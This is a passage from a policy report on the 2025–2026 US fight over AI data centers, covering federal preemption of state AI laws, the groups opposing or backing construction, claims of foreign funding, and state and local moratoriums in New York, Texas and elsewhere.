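| Executive order, December 2025 (in effect) | None directly; uses lawsuits and grant conditions | Spared only in the proposal to Congress |
| White House framework, March 2026 (a recommendation) | Laws on AI development and "undue burdens" on AI | Spares zoning and placement |
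| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (in committee) | Duties on developers to disclose, undergo audits or report incidents about catastrophic risk | Not mentioned, and outside the three areas |
| Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act, August 2026 (in committee) | None | Would protect zoning, siting and permitting off federal land |

Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI laws, as Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. Six months after Trump's December order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump had criticized by name in the order.

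### Where the parallel holds

The federal government claims nuclear power and AI as national matters but lets states decide whether plants and data centers get built, for similar reasons. Zoning and electricity rates were state business long before reactors or AI existed, and few members of Congress want to tell constituents that Washington will decide what goes up beside their homes. The second reason has become stronger since 2025, when the House ban on state AI laws left data centers unprotected from state control. By March 2026, even a White House determined to limit state AI laws had asked Congress not to override state zoning authority.

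AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* urges data center opponents to defend their own local powers by opposing federal preemption of state AI laws. That argument made good sense against the 2025 House bill. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would be a problem for a county only if the county wanted to ask about the models.

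The exemptions also affect what opponents say. If Congress enacted the White House version, a governor who halted data centers explicitly to slow down AI would invite a claim that the state was regulating AI development, and citing the grid instead would carry much less legal risk. Opponents worried about safety would then have the same reason as Vermont's legislators to describe their concern in other terms. Some of this pressure exists already because local zoning boards generally need a reason connected with land use, but that limit comes from state law, which a state legislature can change.

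Like the AEC, the regulator under the FRONTIER Act would also be a promoter of industry, because the bill puts AI security in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. The bill requires outside assessors to be independent of the AI industry, which would help, but the Secretary alone would decide whether to issue an emergency order.

### Where it breaks down

The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is that no federal statute does for AI what the Atomic Energy Act does for reactors. Running a power reactor requires a federal license, so courts could infer that Congress meant to reserve the regulation of reactor safety for the federal government. Training an AI model requires no license, and Congress has not reserved AI safety in the same way. A state's motives therefore matter much less, and it may openly regulate AI safety, as California, New York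 and Illinois have done. For now, the reasons a state can stop a data center more easily than it can regulate AI are more political than legal. Elected officials in the state already have the power to refuse a building, while a law on models exposes the state to federal lawsuits and threats to its grants.

The lawsuits may be weak. The order's first suggested ground is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law about pork, although nearly all the pork sold there came from farms in other states. Even a weak lawsuit can help companies if it delays a law or discourages another state from passing one.

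Even the FRONTIER Act would limit states differently from the 1959 nuclear amendment. Section 9's limits depend on what a state requires of developers, while the amendment's depend partly on why the state acts. A state that refused every reactor because its legislators feared a meltdown would lose in court, but on a plain reading, a state that refused every data center because its legislators feared superintelligent AI would not violate Section 9. Under this bill, at least, opponents of data centers could state that fear openly without losing their case to federal law.

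People who fear AI itself can fight data centers as a substitute for their real target, as antinuclear campaigners did with power plants, but stopping a data center reduces the danger much less than stopping a reactor does. A canceled reactor cannot melt down, whatever reason its opponents gave in court. If Vermont refused a data center, a company could train the same model in Texas and still sell it to Vermonters. Blocking sites in many states at once might slow AI development by making computing scarce, but one county's refusal mostly moves the generators somewhere else.

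Opponents of AI also lack a federal forum like the old licensing hearings, where nuclear opponents who had lost the safety argument at home could raise it again. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer whose model the Secretary suspends can ask for a hearing, but the emergency section gives outsiders no matching right to demand a suspension. State attorneys general could receive reports and sue over violations of the disclosure and assessment rules.

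### Federal power over the building

State control over data centers also lasts only as long as Congress allows it, and Congress has sometimes taken such power away. In 2005, after several coastal communities had fought terminals for importing liquefied natural gas, Congress gave FERC, the federal energy regulator, exclusive authority to approve the terminals' sites.

The federal government is most likely to gain authority over data centers through the electric grid. A data center is usually a retail customer, which puts it under state regulation, but a very large one may connect directly to the high-voltage transmission lines that FERC oversees. The energy secretary wanted FERC to claim authority over such connections for customers larger than 20 MW, and FERC declined in June 2026. If a later commission claimed that authority, states would lose some control over who connects and who pays,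 though a county could still refuse the site.

Congress is also considering data center legislation. The House passed a Republican bill to protect households from data center energy costs, but Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it in September 2026 because he thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Power Rule Exemptions for Data Center Makers Proposed in House* (2026) describes a Republican bill to exempt off-grid power for data centers from federal regulation. A discussion draft from Democratic Senator Markey's office includes federal "certificate requirements for data centers". Supporters of strict local rules would need to read those requirements carefully, since a federal permit can either add to a state's power to refuse a data center or take that power away.

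## Who took up data centers, and what did each group want?

States and counties kept their power over buildings, so groups that already knew how to work with a zoning board or a utility commission could take up data centers immediately. Most asked for much the same things as before. The table gives each kind of group's usual position, though members of every kind disagree among themselves.

| Group | Older aim | Demand about data centers | Demand about AI itself |
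| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food and Water Watch and its co-signers | Stop fracking, pipelines and polluting plants | A national halt until Congress writes rules | Names job losses but asks for no particular AI rule |
| Large environmental groups such as the Sierra Club | Replace coal and gas with clean power | New clean power for each project | Little or none |
| Consumer advocates | Lower utility bills | A legal duty on data centers to pay their own costs | Little or none |
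| Local residents' groups | Protect land, water and quiet | Refusal of a particular project | Varies by speaker |
| Building trades unions | Steady work at union wages | More construction, with union labor | Little or none |
| Utilities | Growth that justifies new investment | Connection, under long contracts | None |
| Gas and nuclear producers | More sales | Fast permits and long-term purchases | None |
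| Data center industry | Tax relief, quick permits and cheap power | The same, with voluntary promises to pay | One light national standard, for the AI companies |

### The call for a halt

Food and Water Watch had campaigned since 2005 against fracking, pipelines, factory farms and private ownership of water systems. In October 2025 it became the first national organization to call for a full moratorium on new data centers, according to *Manufactured Outrage* (2026), a hostile report by Power the Future, a group that promotes fossil fuels. One of its organizers told Wired that New York's moratorium bill was "our idea".

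Food and Water Watch sent Congress two letters asking for a national moratorium on data centers. More than 230 organizations signed the December 2025 letter, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (Food and Water Watch, 2025), and more than 520 signed the June 2026 letter (Food and Water Watch, 2026). Many signers are named for earlier fights. They include Frack Action, the Property Rights and Pipeline Center, and Citizens' Resistance at Fermi Two, which opposes a reactor on the Michigan site where another reactor partly melted down in 1966.

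The jump from 230 to 520 signers overstates how far the campaign spread in six months. More than 30 of the June signers are branches of Third Act, a climate organization for older Americans, and a few groups are listed twice. But ten of the June signers mention data centers in their names, four of them in Indiana, compared with one in December. National campaigners were recruiting people who had organized against a specific data center.

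### Two letters, six harms

Each letter contains a bulleted list of the harms of data center growth.

| Harm | December 2025 | June 2026 | What causes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity use | If data centers triple, as much as 30 million households use | Same | The buildings |
| Water use | If data centers triple, as much as 18.5 million households use | Same | The buildings |
| Climate change | 56% of their electricity comes from fossil fuels | Same, with a line on the poor and minority communities that the pollution harms | The buildings |
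| Electricity prices | Up 21.3% from 2021 to 2024 | Up 31% from 2020 to 2025 | The buildings, according to the signers |
| Job losses | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in five years | Same | AI |
| Harm to Tribal Nations | Not listed | Strain on tribal land and governments; AI that misrepresents tribal languages and history | Both |

Four of the five harms in the December letter concern what data centers consume, and one concerns what AI does. In June the signers added a sixth harm, which is partly about AI. The second paragraph of both letters also lists "social instability and economic concentration" among the effects of AI, without explaining either. Neither letter mentions privacy, chatbots' effects on children, fraud, weapons or loss of human control.

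The signers attribute the price increases largely to data centers, although according to the research discussed earlier, aging grids caused most of the recent rise. Job losses are the only harm in the December list that comes from AI itself, and for these the signers rely on a May 2025 forecast by "an AI executive", evidently Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, sells AI.

The letters request a halt "until adequate regulations can be enacted" to protect communities, families, health and the environment. A law on water, power and pollution might satisfy that request without regulating AI. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill goes further and would pause construction until Congress legislates on the economic, environmental and safety effects of AI, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

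The AI part of the message shrank further in the press releases. The December release, Food and Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025), summarized the letter as about energy, water and utility costs. The June release, Food and Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), contains statements from eight organizations, and none of them mentions a harm that AI does once it is running. Andrea Marpillero-Colomina of GreenLatinos described the AI and cryptocurrency boom in terms of environmental damage and household costs, as "fossil fuel pollution in our air", drained rivers and higher electric bills.

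### Conditions instead of a halt

The Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund did not sign either letter. All three have generally argued for conditions on data centers, such as new clean power for each project and rates that keep its costs off other customers' bills. This preference comes from their older campaigns. The Sierra Club spent years persuading utilities to close coal plants, and data center demand gives utilities a reason to keep those plants open or build gas ones. A company that pays for enough new wind, solar and storage removes most of that problem, but its data center can still be noisy and strain a small town's water supply.

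The two camps overlap. Power the Future counts Sierra Club campaigns on data centers in at least six states, and the club's Georgia chapter gives volunteers talking points and sample emails. Georgia Conservation Voters signed the June letter. Both camps also want to keep the laws that let them challenge individual projects. According to Deceleration's *100+ Groups Urge Congress to Reject Rushed Data Center Approvals* (2026), nearly 120 groups asked Congress in April 2026 to reject faster approvals, which they said would weaken the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the environmental review law that Rifkin had used against the frost experiment.

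Consumer advocates mostly want enforceable rules about who pays the costs that data centers cause. The Utility Reform Network in California, which has fought the state's utilities over rates since the 1970s, supports a state bill to protect other customers from those costs. Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition went further and signed both letters. Its director, Kerwin Olson, blamed "monopoly utilities" as well as technology companies. Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies to business, signed in June. It estimates that the Texas sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state about $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

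A good rate rule could fully satisfy a consumer advocate, and a clean-power rule could give a climate group much of what it wants. Neither would do much for a family living 300 yards from the site. Residents' groups usually want one project gone, and some of their members would lose interest if the company moved it to the next county. That makes them the hardest opponents for a developer to win over with concessions, and a national campaign may lose their support more easily than that of other groups.

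### The groups that want to build

Building trades unions lose work whenever a county rejects a data center. Electricians and pipefitters care little that a finished data center employs few people, because they expect to move on to another site. Their national federation, North America's Building Trades Unions, has backed data center construction, and local unions typically ask for an agreement to hire union labor before work starts. The forecast loss of office jobs would mostly affect other unions' members. No building trades union signed the June letter, and the one obvious union signer was a local of federal government employees. Some union members therefore want protection from AI while others want the work of building data centers, and both groups often belong to the same state federation.

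Utilities earn a regulated return on what they invest, so their shareholders gain when a customer needs a new power plant and new lines. If a data center closes early or never reaches its planned size, the remaining customers may have to pay for the equipment. In 2024 the utility AEP proposed to make large data centers in Ohio pay for most of the power they had requested, whether or not they used it. Technology companies and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main lobby, opposed the plan, but regulators approved a version of it in 2025.

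Gas and nuclear producers compete to supply data centers, but both benefit when more are built. The groups that wrote to Congress in April accused fossil fuel companies of pushing for quick approvals while ignoring the effects on communities. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that melted down in 1979 but undamaged by the accident. The federal government later lent the project $1 billion. The restart gives antinuclear groups a direct reason to oppose data centers, and several signed the moratorium letters. The gas producers' argument resembles the one Mills made for coal in 1999, but this time the demand is real.

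The Data Center Coalition has traditionally asked for sales tax exemptions, quick permits and the same electricity rates as other large customers. Its officials point to the tax revenue and investment that data centers bring. The companies that own the largest data centers have their own lobbyists on AI itself, and several have asked for a single light federal standard in place of state laws. Two days after the November 2026 midterms, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds. It also asked officials for "clear rules for how the industry builds", a request about construction and not AI models.

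### Critics of AI who took up zoning

The AI Now Institute worked on AI before it took up data centers. Two researchers founded it in 2017 to study the social effects of AI, and for years it wrote about facial recognition, biased algorithms and the power of large technology companies. It now publishes material for people who want to stop a data center from being built. Besides the toolkit on jobs and the defense of local powers described earlier, it asks Congress to restrain White House orders that speed up data centers and override state and local authority.

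Other groups have done the same. MediaJustice, which works on communications and race, and the Athena Coalition, which formed to oppose Amazon's power over workers and towns, signed the June letter. According to the Daily Wire, a report for Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a critic of the movement, found activists connecting data centers with policing, immigration enforcement and surveillance.

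These critics have a good practical reason to use siting and utility law, because Congress has not created a regulator that can reject an AI model, while hundreds of local boards can reject a data center. In Snow and colleagues' terms, they are bridging from AI to electricity, as ratepayer groups bridge from electricity to AI. The two kinds of group may take the same side at a hearing but want different outcomes. If a company agrees to recycle its water and pay for its own power lines, the ratepayer group has what it wanted, but a critic of surveillance has gained at most some time and new allies.

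### A pledge for Republicans

Members of Congress split by party much more over data centers than over other AI questions. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

The division is much weaker outside Washington. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) puts the share of the opposition led by Republicans at 55%. The group HumansFirst coordinated 142 protests in 42 states on one day in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). Conservatives could fit data centers into an older fight of their own. One of the group's founders, a former Tea Party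 leader, compares the protests to that movement's 2009 campaign against taxes and government overreach.

Democratic candidates tended to stress utility bills, tax breaks and the wealth of data center owners. Republican leaders in Washington stressed growth and competition with China. In August Trump wrote that only communities wanting to end up "backwards and poor" should refuse data centers, which was awkward for Republicans in places that were refusing them.

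The Ratepayer Protection Pledge gave those Republicans something else to say. Under the March 2026 proclamation, Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), seven companies promised to:

- build, bring or buy the power their data centers need;
- pay for all the new lines and upgrades that serve them;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power;
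- invest in local communities and coordinate with grid operators.

The companies were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Paying for unused power was close to what the industry had resisted in Ohio. The only harm mentioned in the proclamation is higher electricity costs for households. It does not require clean power or cover water, noise, farmland, job losses or anything an AI system might do. A Republican could therefore support construction and oppose higher bills without taking a position on the other issues.

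By July, 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, 55 of them utilities, had joined the pledge, according to *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026). Trump said the pledge would lower utility bills. Matthew Freedman of the Utility Reform Network complained that companies that had signed it were opposing California legislation that would have required them to keep it.

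The companies' pledge to pay the full cost was not binding, so it was not a fair test of whether beliefs about energy drive the opposition. If they do, a binding pledge should satisfy at least the consumer advocates. Freedman's objection is what a sincere consumer advocate would say. Food and Water Watch called the pledge "wholly inadequate" on the day of the signing, in *Comprehensive Report Details Case for Nationwide Moratorium on New Data Centers*. That reaction also fits the group's older beliefs, since the pledge left companies free to burn gas.

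Some Republicans preferred laws to promises. In May, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed the pledge in July and ordered a pause less than two weeks later.

### Georgia, then the midterms

Republicans had already lost two statewide races over electricity. In November 2025, Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard defeated Republican members of Georgia's utility commission, each with more than 60% of the vote. No Democrat had won a state-level office in a statewide Georgia election since 2006. Johnson and Hubbard campaigned on Georgia Power's repeated rate increases and on the new plants it wanted to build, largely for data centers.

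Data centers probably caused less of the increase in Georgia's power bills than the campaign suggested. The expansion of the Vogtle nuclear plant ran seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, and a 2009 state law let Georgia Power charge customers for financing it during construction, a kind of charge Missouri voters banned in 1976. Natural gas had also become more expensive. Voters had good reason to blame the commission, which had approved the increases. The election did not stop the old commission from approving nearly 10,000 megawatts of new supply in December, before the winners took office, and Republicans still held three of the five seats afterward.

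In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on them by more than three to one, according to ABC News. Democrats won control of Congress and took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. Most winners therefore took a position that both building trades unions and environmental groups could accept.

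Both Republicans and Democrats used the issue against their opponents. In Wisconsin the Republican candidate for governor attacked the Democrat, David Crowley, for being too soft on data centers. Crowley had opposed a moratorium, but he came out for one and won. In Texas the Democrat Clayton Tucker won the race for agriculture commissioner after promising to fight data centers, and said ranchers everywhere had worried about water. In Ohio Senator Jon Husted had sponsored a Ratepayer Protection Act to keep the cost of grid upgrades off other customers' bills. The bill failed, and Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, whose advertisements accused him of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies.

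It is hard to say how much data centers changed the results. They were not among the top issues for most voters, and Democrats gained in a year when people were unhappy about prices generally. Newsweek emphasizes that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had booster scores on AI. That would be evidence of an effect only if Republicans who won had lower scores, but the party averages 3.64 on data centers, so it probably has many boosters in safe seats too.

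### Is the opposition foreign-funded?

In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in a huge data center in Utah, claimed to have found two "cells" there working for China. Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee then asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. TechNet, the technology industry's lobby, welcomed the request.

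The best evidence of Chinese involvement comes from OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the subject but also reported evidence against a large Chinese role. Its *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts probably run by a private Chinese firm for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centers for higher power bills, often linking to genuine news stories. The posts got "no authentic engagement", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, said the debate already existed and there was no sign the operation had succeeded.

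There is little evidence for O'Leary's claim. One of the supposed cells, Alliance for a Better Utah, reported about $200,000 in revenue for 2024, about the same as in other years, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Both organizations denied taking Chinese money. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, had not found much evidence either, but could not rule out secret payments. O'Leary eventually agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of Utah's Senate, a Republican, raised concerns.

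A more serious accusation is that Neville Roy Singham and the left-wing groups he funds act for China. Singham is an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and has given such groups large sums. The Party for Socialism and Liberation, which has close ties to groups Singham funds, campaigned for a halt in Prince George's County, Maryland, and knocked on doors in Charlotte, North Carolina, before both places adopted moratoriums, according to the Washington Free Beacon. Singham faced a grand jury investigation by July 2026, according to *Senator targets alleged China-linked Singham network in fiery floor speech* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jim Banks. Singham and the groups deny acting for China, and prosecutors had not charged any of them when the Daily Wire reported the denials. Even if the accusation is true, it would cover only one party's work in a few places.

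European money is much better documented, but its connection to data centers is loose. The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* counts nearly $40 million from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and several European donors as going to signers of the December letter. But about half went to the Sierra Club, the Indivisible Project and 350.org, and none of those national organizations signed, although some local 350 and Indivisible groups did. Much of the rest went to groups that have long campaigned on incinerators, oil and banking. The Wyss Foundation said its grants were unrelated to the letter.

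Food and Water Watch does not name its individual donors. Power the Future traces $8.25 million of the group's 2023 income to two American community foundations that manage accounts for donors who may stay anonymous. Critics can fairly object to this anonymity, but it does not show that the money was foreign. Power the Future has stronger evidence that national organizations provide local opponents with lawyers, model letters and advertising. It also concedes that the residents at the hearings are real and that their worries about water and power bills are legitimate.

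The dates in Power the Future's own report are the best evidence against the idea that national groups manufactured the opposition. The report estimates that opponents disrupted $98 billion in projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. Some regional groups were already active by then, and Virginia's Piedmont Environmental Council had been running advertisements since late 2024. But Food and Water Watch did not call for a national moratorium until October 2025, and the first letter to Congress followed in December.

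## What do the data center bills, local bans and ballot measures of 2025 and 2026 cover?

Most of the laws, bills and local bans that followed these campaigns deal with data centers' electricity, water, noise, land and tax breaks. Very few address what the computers inside are used for.

### From tax breaks to rules

As recently as the summer of 2025, many state legislators were trying to attract data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, compared two sets of bills. About 98 of the 308 bills in the older set, or 32%, would have introduced or increased incentives. In the newer set, from the 2026 legislatures, only about 54 of 473 bills, or 11%, would do so, and some of those would pay companies to reduce a harm, for example by capturing waste heat. The two sets may share a few bills because some legislatures began their sessions in early 2025,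 and any overlap would make the change look smaller than it was.

The newer bills also address complaints that the older ones rarely covered. Some limit the secrecy agreements that developers sign with local officials. Others require a company to set aside money to restore the site if it abandons the project, and others help local governments write zoning rules.

By the end of July 2026, legislatures had adopted 47 of the newer measures:

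- 16 imposed new regulations on data centers.
- 12 called for data collection, a study or a report.
- 9 cut back existing incentives.
- 2 increased incentives, and both dated from April 2025.

Bernard does not classify the other eight. He doubts that studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks will do much to slow construction.

None of the 47 is a federal law. Members of Congress had introduced 43 data center bills, 14 of which proposed new regulations. At least 13 named AI in their titles. Bernard found that objections to AI itself were "almost entirely absent" from the state bills, although they motivate some of the activists.

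That contrast is a little less sharp than it looks. A title can name AI to promote it, and Bernard's 13 include bills on both sides. He also looked only at data center bills, so a legislator's separate bill on chatbots would not appear in his counts. New York, for example, regulates the developers of the most capable models under its RAISE Act, which is separate from anything it has done on data centers. The finding that data center bills have expressed few worries about AI therefore doesn't mean that states have ignored AI.

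Bernard tracks the bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group with an interest in showing that legislators have turned against data centers. That interest matters most for the claim that almost 90% of the newer bills address or investigate problems. The category includes any bill that shows "dampened enthusiasm", and someone friendlier to the industry might classify many of those bills differently. The figures for titles and adopted laws depend much less on judgment. The group gains nothing obvious from the finding about AI, and the text of the bills is a better check on that finding than the group's motives.

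### The harms in the bills

New York's legislature considered two moratorium bills in 2026. The first, published by the New York State Senate (2026) in February, would have stopped every state and local permit for data centers of 20 MW or more for at least three years. Its ten opening findings cover electricity demand, fossil fuels, the state's climate commitments, power prices, water, farmland and electronic waste. Two of the figures, on fossil fuels and water, also appear in the letter that Food and Water Watch and its allies sent to Congress two months earlier. AI comes up once, in the tenth finding, which is about companies replacing AI hardware every few years and throwing the old equipment away.

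The bill that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), lists what state officials must study and what developers must pay for. It has no legislative findings and never mentions AI. The table compares both bills with the order New York's governor signed in July and the audit Texas began in August.

| Measure | Electricity | Water | Air, noise and land | Money and labor |
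| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's February bill | Demand, fossil fuels, household bills, strain on the grid | Use, discharges, water bills | Greenhouse gases, air pollution, noise, farmland, electronic waste | Land values and property taxes |
| New York's June bill | Use, sources of power, the cost of serving data centers | Use, warm discharges, strain on local systems | The same | Tax breaks, construction wages |
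| New York's July order | The cost of upgrades, strain on the grid | Supply | Air quality, effects on host communities | Payments to host communities |
| Texas's August audit | Reliance on the grid or on-site power | Sources and cooling technology | Effects on communities | Tax breaks, ownership |

The June bill has something for nearly every group that took up the issue of data centers. Consumer advocates would get a separate class of electricity rates that makes large data centers pay all the costs of serving them. Climate groups would get a requirement that a third of a data center's power be renewable from 2030, rising to 90% from 2040. Building trades unions would get prevailing wages on construction. Residents would get a public hearing at least three months before any permit. Before the hearing, the company would have to explain its energy use, water use and tax breaks, but not what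 it planned to run on the machines.

Moratorium bills in other states mostly follow the same pattern. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research center in Albany, counted 14 states that had considered one by June. The conditions for ending each pause are a fair guide to the sponsors' concerns. Minnesota's would last until the utility commission had reported, and at least until July 2027. Virginia's would end in July 2028, or sooner if the backlog of grid connection requests cleared. South Carolina's would last until the legislature adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework", a vague term that could cover almost anything. Vermont's comes closest to a bill about AI, since it would pause "AI data centers" of 100 MW or more until 2030, but the term refers to a kind of building, and the bill requires a study of the impact.

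The July order in New York exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. A hospital group could therefore build a data center when an AI company could not build one of the same size. The exemption is based on a judgment about which uses are worth the power, not about whether a particular AI system is dangerous.

### Maine and New York

Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium. The bill would have stopped data centers above 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24, 2026. According to the Rockefeller Institute, Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project under way at a former paper mill in Jay.

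Both houses of New York's legislature passed a data center moratorium bill on June 4, at the end of the session (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). The sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, credited Food and Water Watch and a coalition of environmental justice groups in her announcement (New York State Senate, 2026, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). Although Gonzalez chairs the Senate's technology committee, the announcement mentions energy bills, natural resources and pollution but not AI.

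The bill was milder than February's. It would stop only permits from the state's environmental department, and only for a year. The department would have up to 18 months to finish its report on the harms, so the pause could end six months before officials knew what rules to recommend.

Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. Hochul had previously wanted to leave the matter to local governments, but on July 14 signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a moratorium in force. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) sets out how it differs from the bill:

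- It applies from 50 MW, while the bill applies from 20 MW.
- It leaves alone any application that the environmental department had already marked complete.
- It lasts until the state finishes an environmental review. Hochul has described this as taking about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline.
- It creates no new electricity or water rates and no renewable power requirement.

Neither the order nor the June bill covers local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can still go ahead. The order also applies to a relatively small market. According to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*, the New York and New Jersey market had 657 MW of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, while Virginia had 11,275 MW. But New York had 39 pending applications for hyperscale sites and only four sites in operation, so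 the order came before most of the construction it was meant to control.

Food and Water Watch welcomed the order and asked for a longer one. The head of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union said it "kills good-paying union jobs".

The legislature's bill was still pending in December. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* explains that a New York governor has ten days to act on a bill once the legislature delivers it, but the two branches often agree to delay delivery. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that Gonzalez spoke at a rally on December 2, as the bill was making its way to Hochul's desk. If Hochul signs it, the threshold will fall to 20 MW, and companies that designed their projects to come in under 50 MW will have to wait.

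### Texas

Texas paused data centers in two stages, and the August stage did not cover environmental permits. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the state's utility commission and to ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. He told them to approve no more data centers until they had audited every one seeking a grid connection, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). Data centers already in operation could keep running. KUT's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large projects might face delays and that many others fell outside the order. The table above gives the audit's questions, as listed in Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*.

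On September 21, Abbott added environmental permits to his data center pause. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, described this as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the November election. Two watchdog groups then counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after Abbott ordered a halt (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental agency replied that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*).

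On November 18, about two weeks after the election, Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported that the agency was reviewing permits again. The pause had lasted about eight weeks. The timing makes the pause look like a campaign measure, though the agency may have had administrative reasons for ending it then.

Texans had fewer local ways to stop a project than New Yorkers did. According to Fox 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*, Hill County adopted a moratorium, developers sued, and within weeks the county withdrew it and issued a checklist for large developments instead. In Angelina County, the head of the county government told residents that the legislature had deliberately left counties without the power to stop development, and advised them to call their state lawmakers.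 When local boards have no authority, residents' complaints go to the state, which may partly explain why a Republican governor who had courted the industry had to respond to them.

### Bans by counties and towns

Most action has been local. In March 2026, for example, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, voted unanimously to stop accepting new applications for large data centers for 180 days. The best national count is in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian 2026), a University of Oslo study that matched 2,191 data center projects with a database of local moratoriums and other restrictions. It covers all 3,222 American counties and county equivalents from January 2017 to October 2026.

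Local governments adopted 603 restrictions in that time, 534 of them in 2026. The restrictions are spread over 445 counties, where a county counts if any government in it acted, even a single small town that passed a moratorium. Of the 603 restrictions, 502 were still active in their original form, and only six had been rescinded.

The overall trend in these counts is probably right, but the details are less reliable. Systematic searches for the database ran only from May to July 2026, which may exaggerate the share of records from that year. Of the 603 records, 234 are marked as needing a further check of the source.

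Officials in 256 of the 445 counties restricted data centers although no project was recorded there. This counts somewhat against two of the five tests, because there was no developer to blame and no application that forced a vote. Some of these counties may have had an unrecorded project, since developers often negotiate in secret. Others were evidently preparing for future proposals, since crowded hearings nearby give a council reason to write its rules before a company arrives.

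Counties with a recorded project still acted much more often than the rest (27% compared with 10%), as the tests would predict. The announcement itself seems to matter. In an average month, about one county in a thousand adopted its first restriction. After an announcement, the monthly rate rose by 0.89 percentage points (95% interval 0.53 to 1.25). The increase was 1.76 points in the first six months and much smaller after that.

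Miklian also looked at whether restrictions spread from one county to another through opposition groups that worked in both. The results are weaker than the strong proximity effect described in the abstract. When a neighboring county with a shared group had just acted, a county's monthly rate was 5.76 points higher, with an interval from -1.22 to 12.73, and the estimate depends on five cases. The data on the groups are also poor. A check of 100 records from the tracker that identified them found full support for the named group in only seven.

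Local restrictions may spread through news coverage without any organization's involvement. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County, Iowa, had paused new data center applications. Seven weeks later, the city council in Waterloo, in another county, did the same. Residents there had pressed for a pause after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

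### Did the restrictions stop construction?

Miklian's main comparison covers the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. For 110 of them, the county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the next five months. By October 2026, builders had started work on 18 of those 110 projects (16%) and on 370 of the other 788 (47%).

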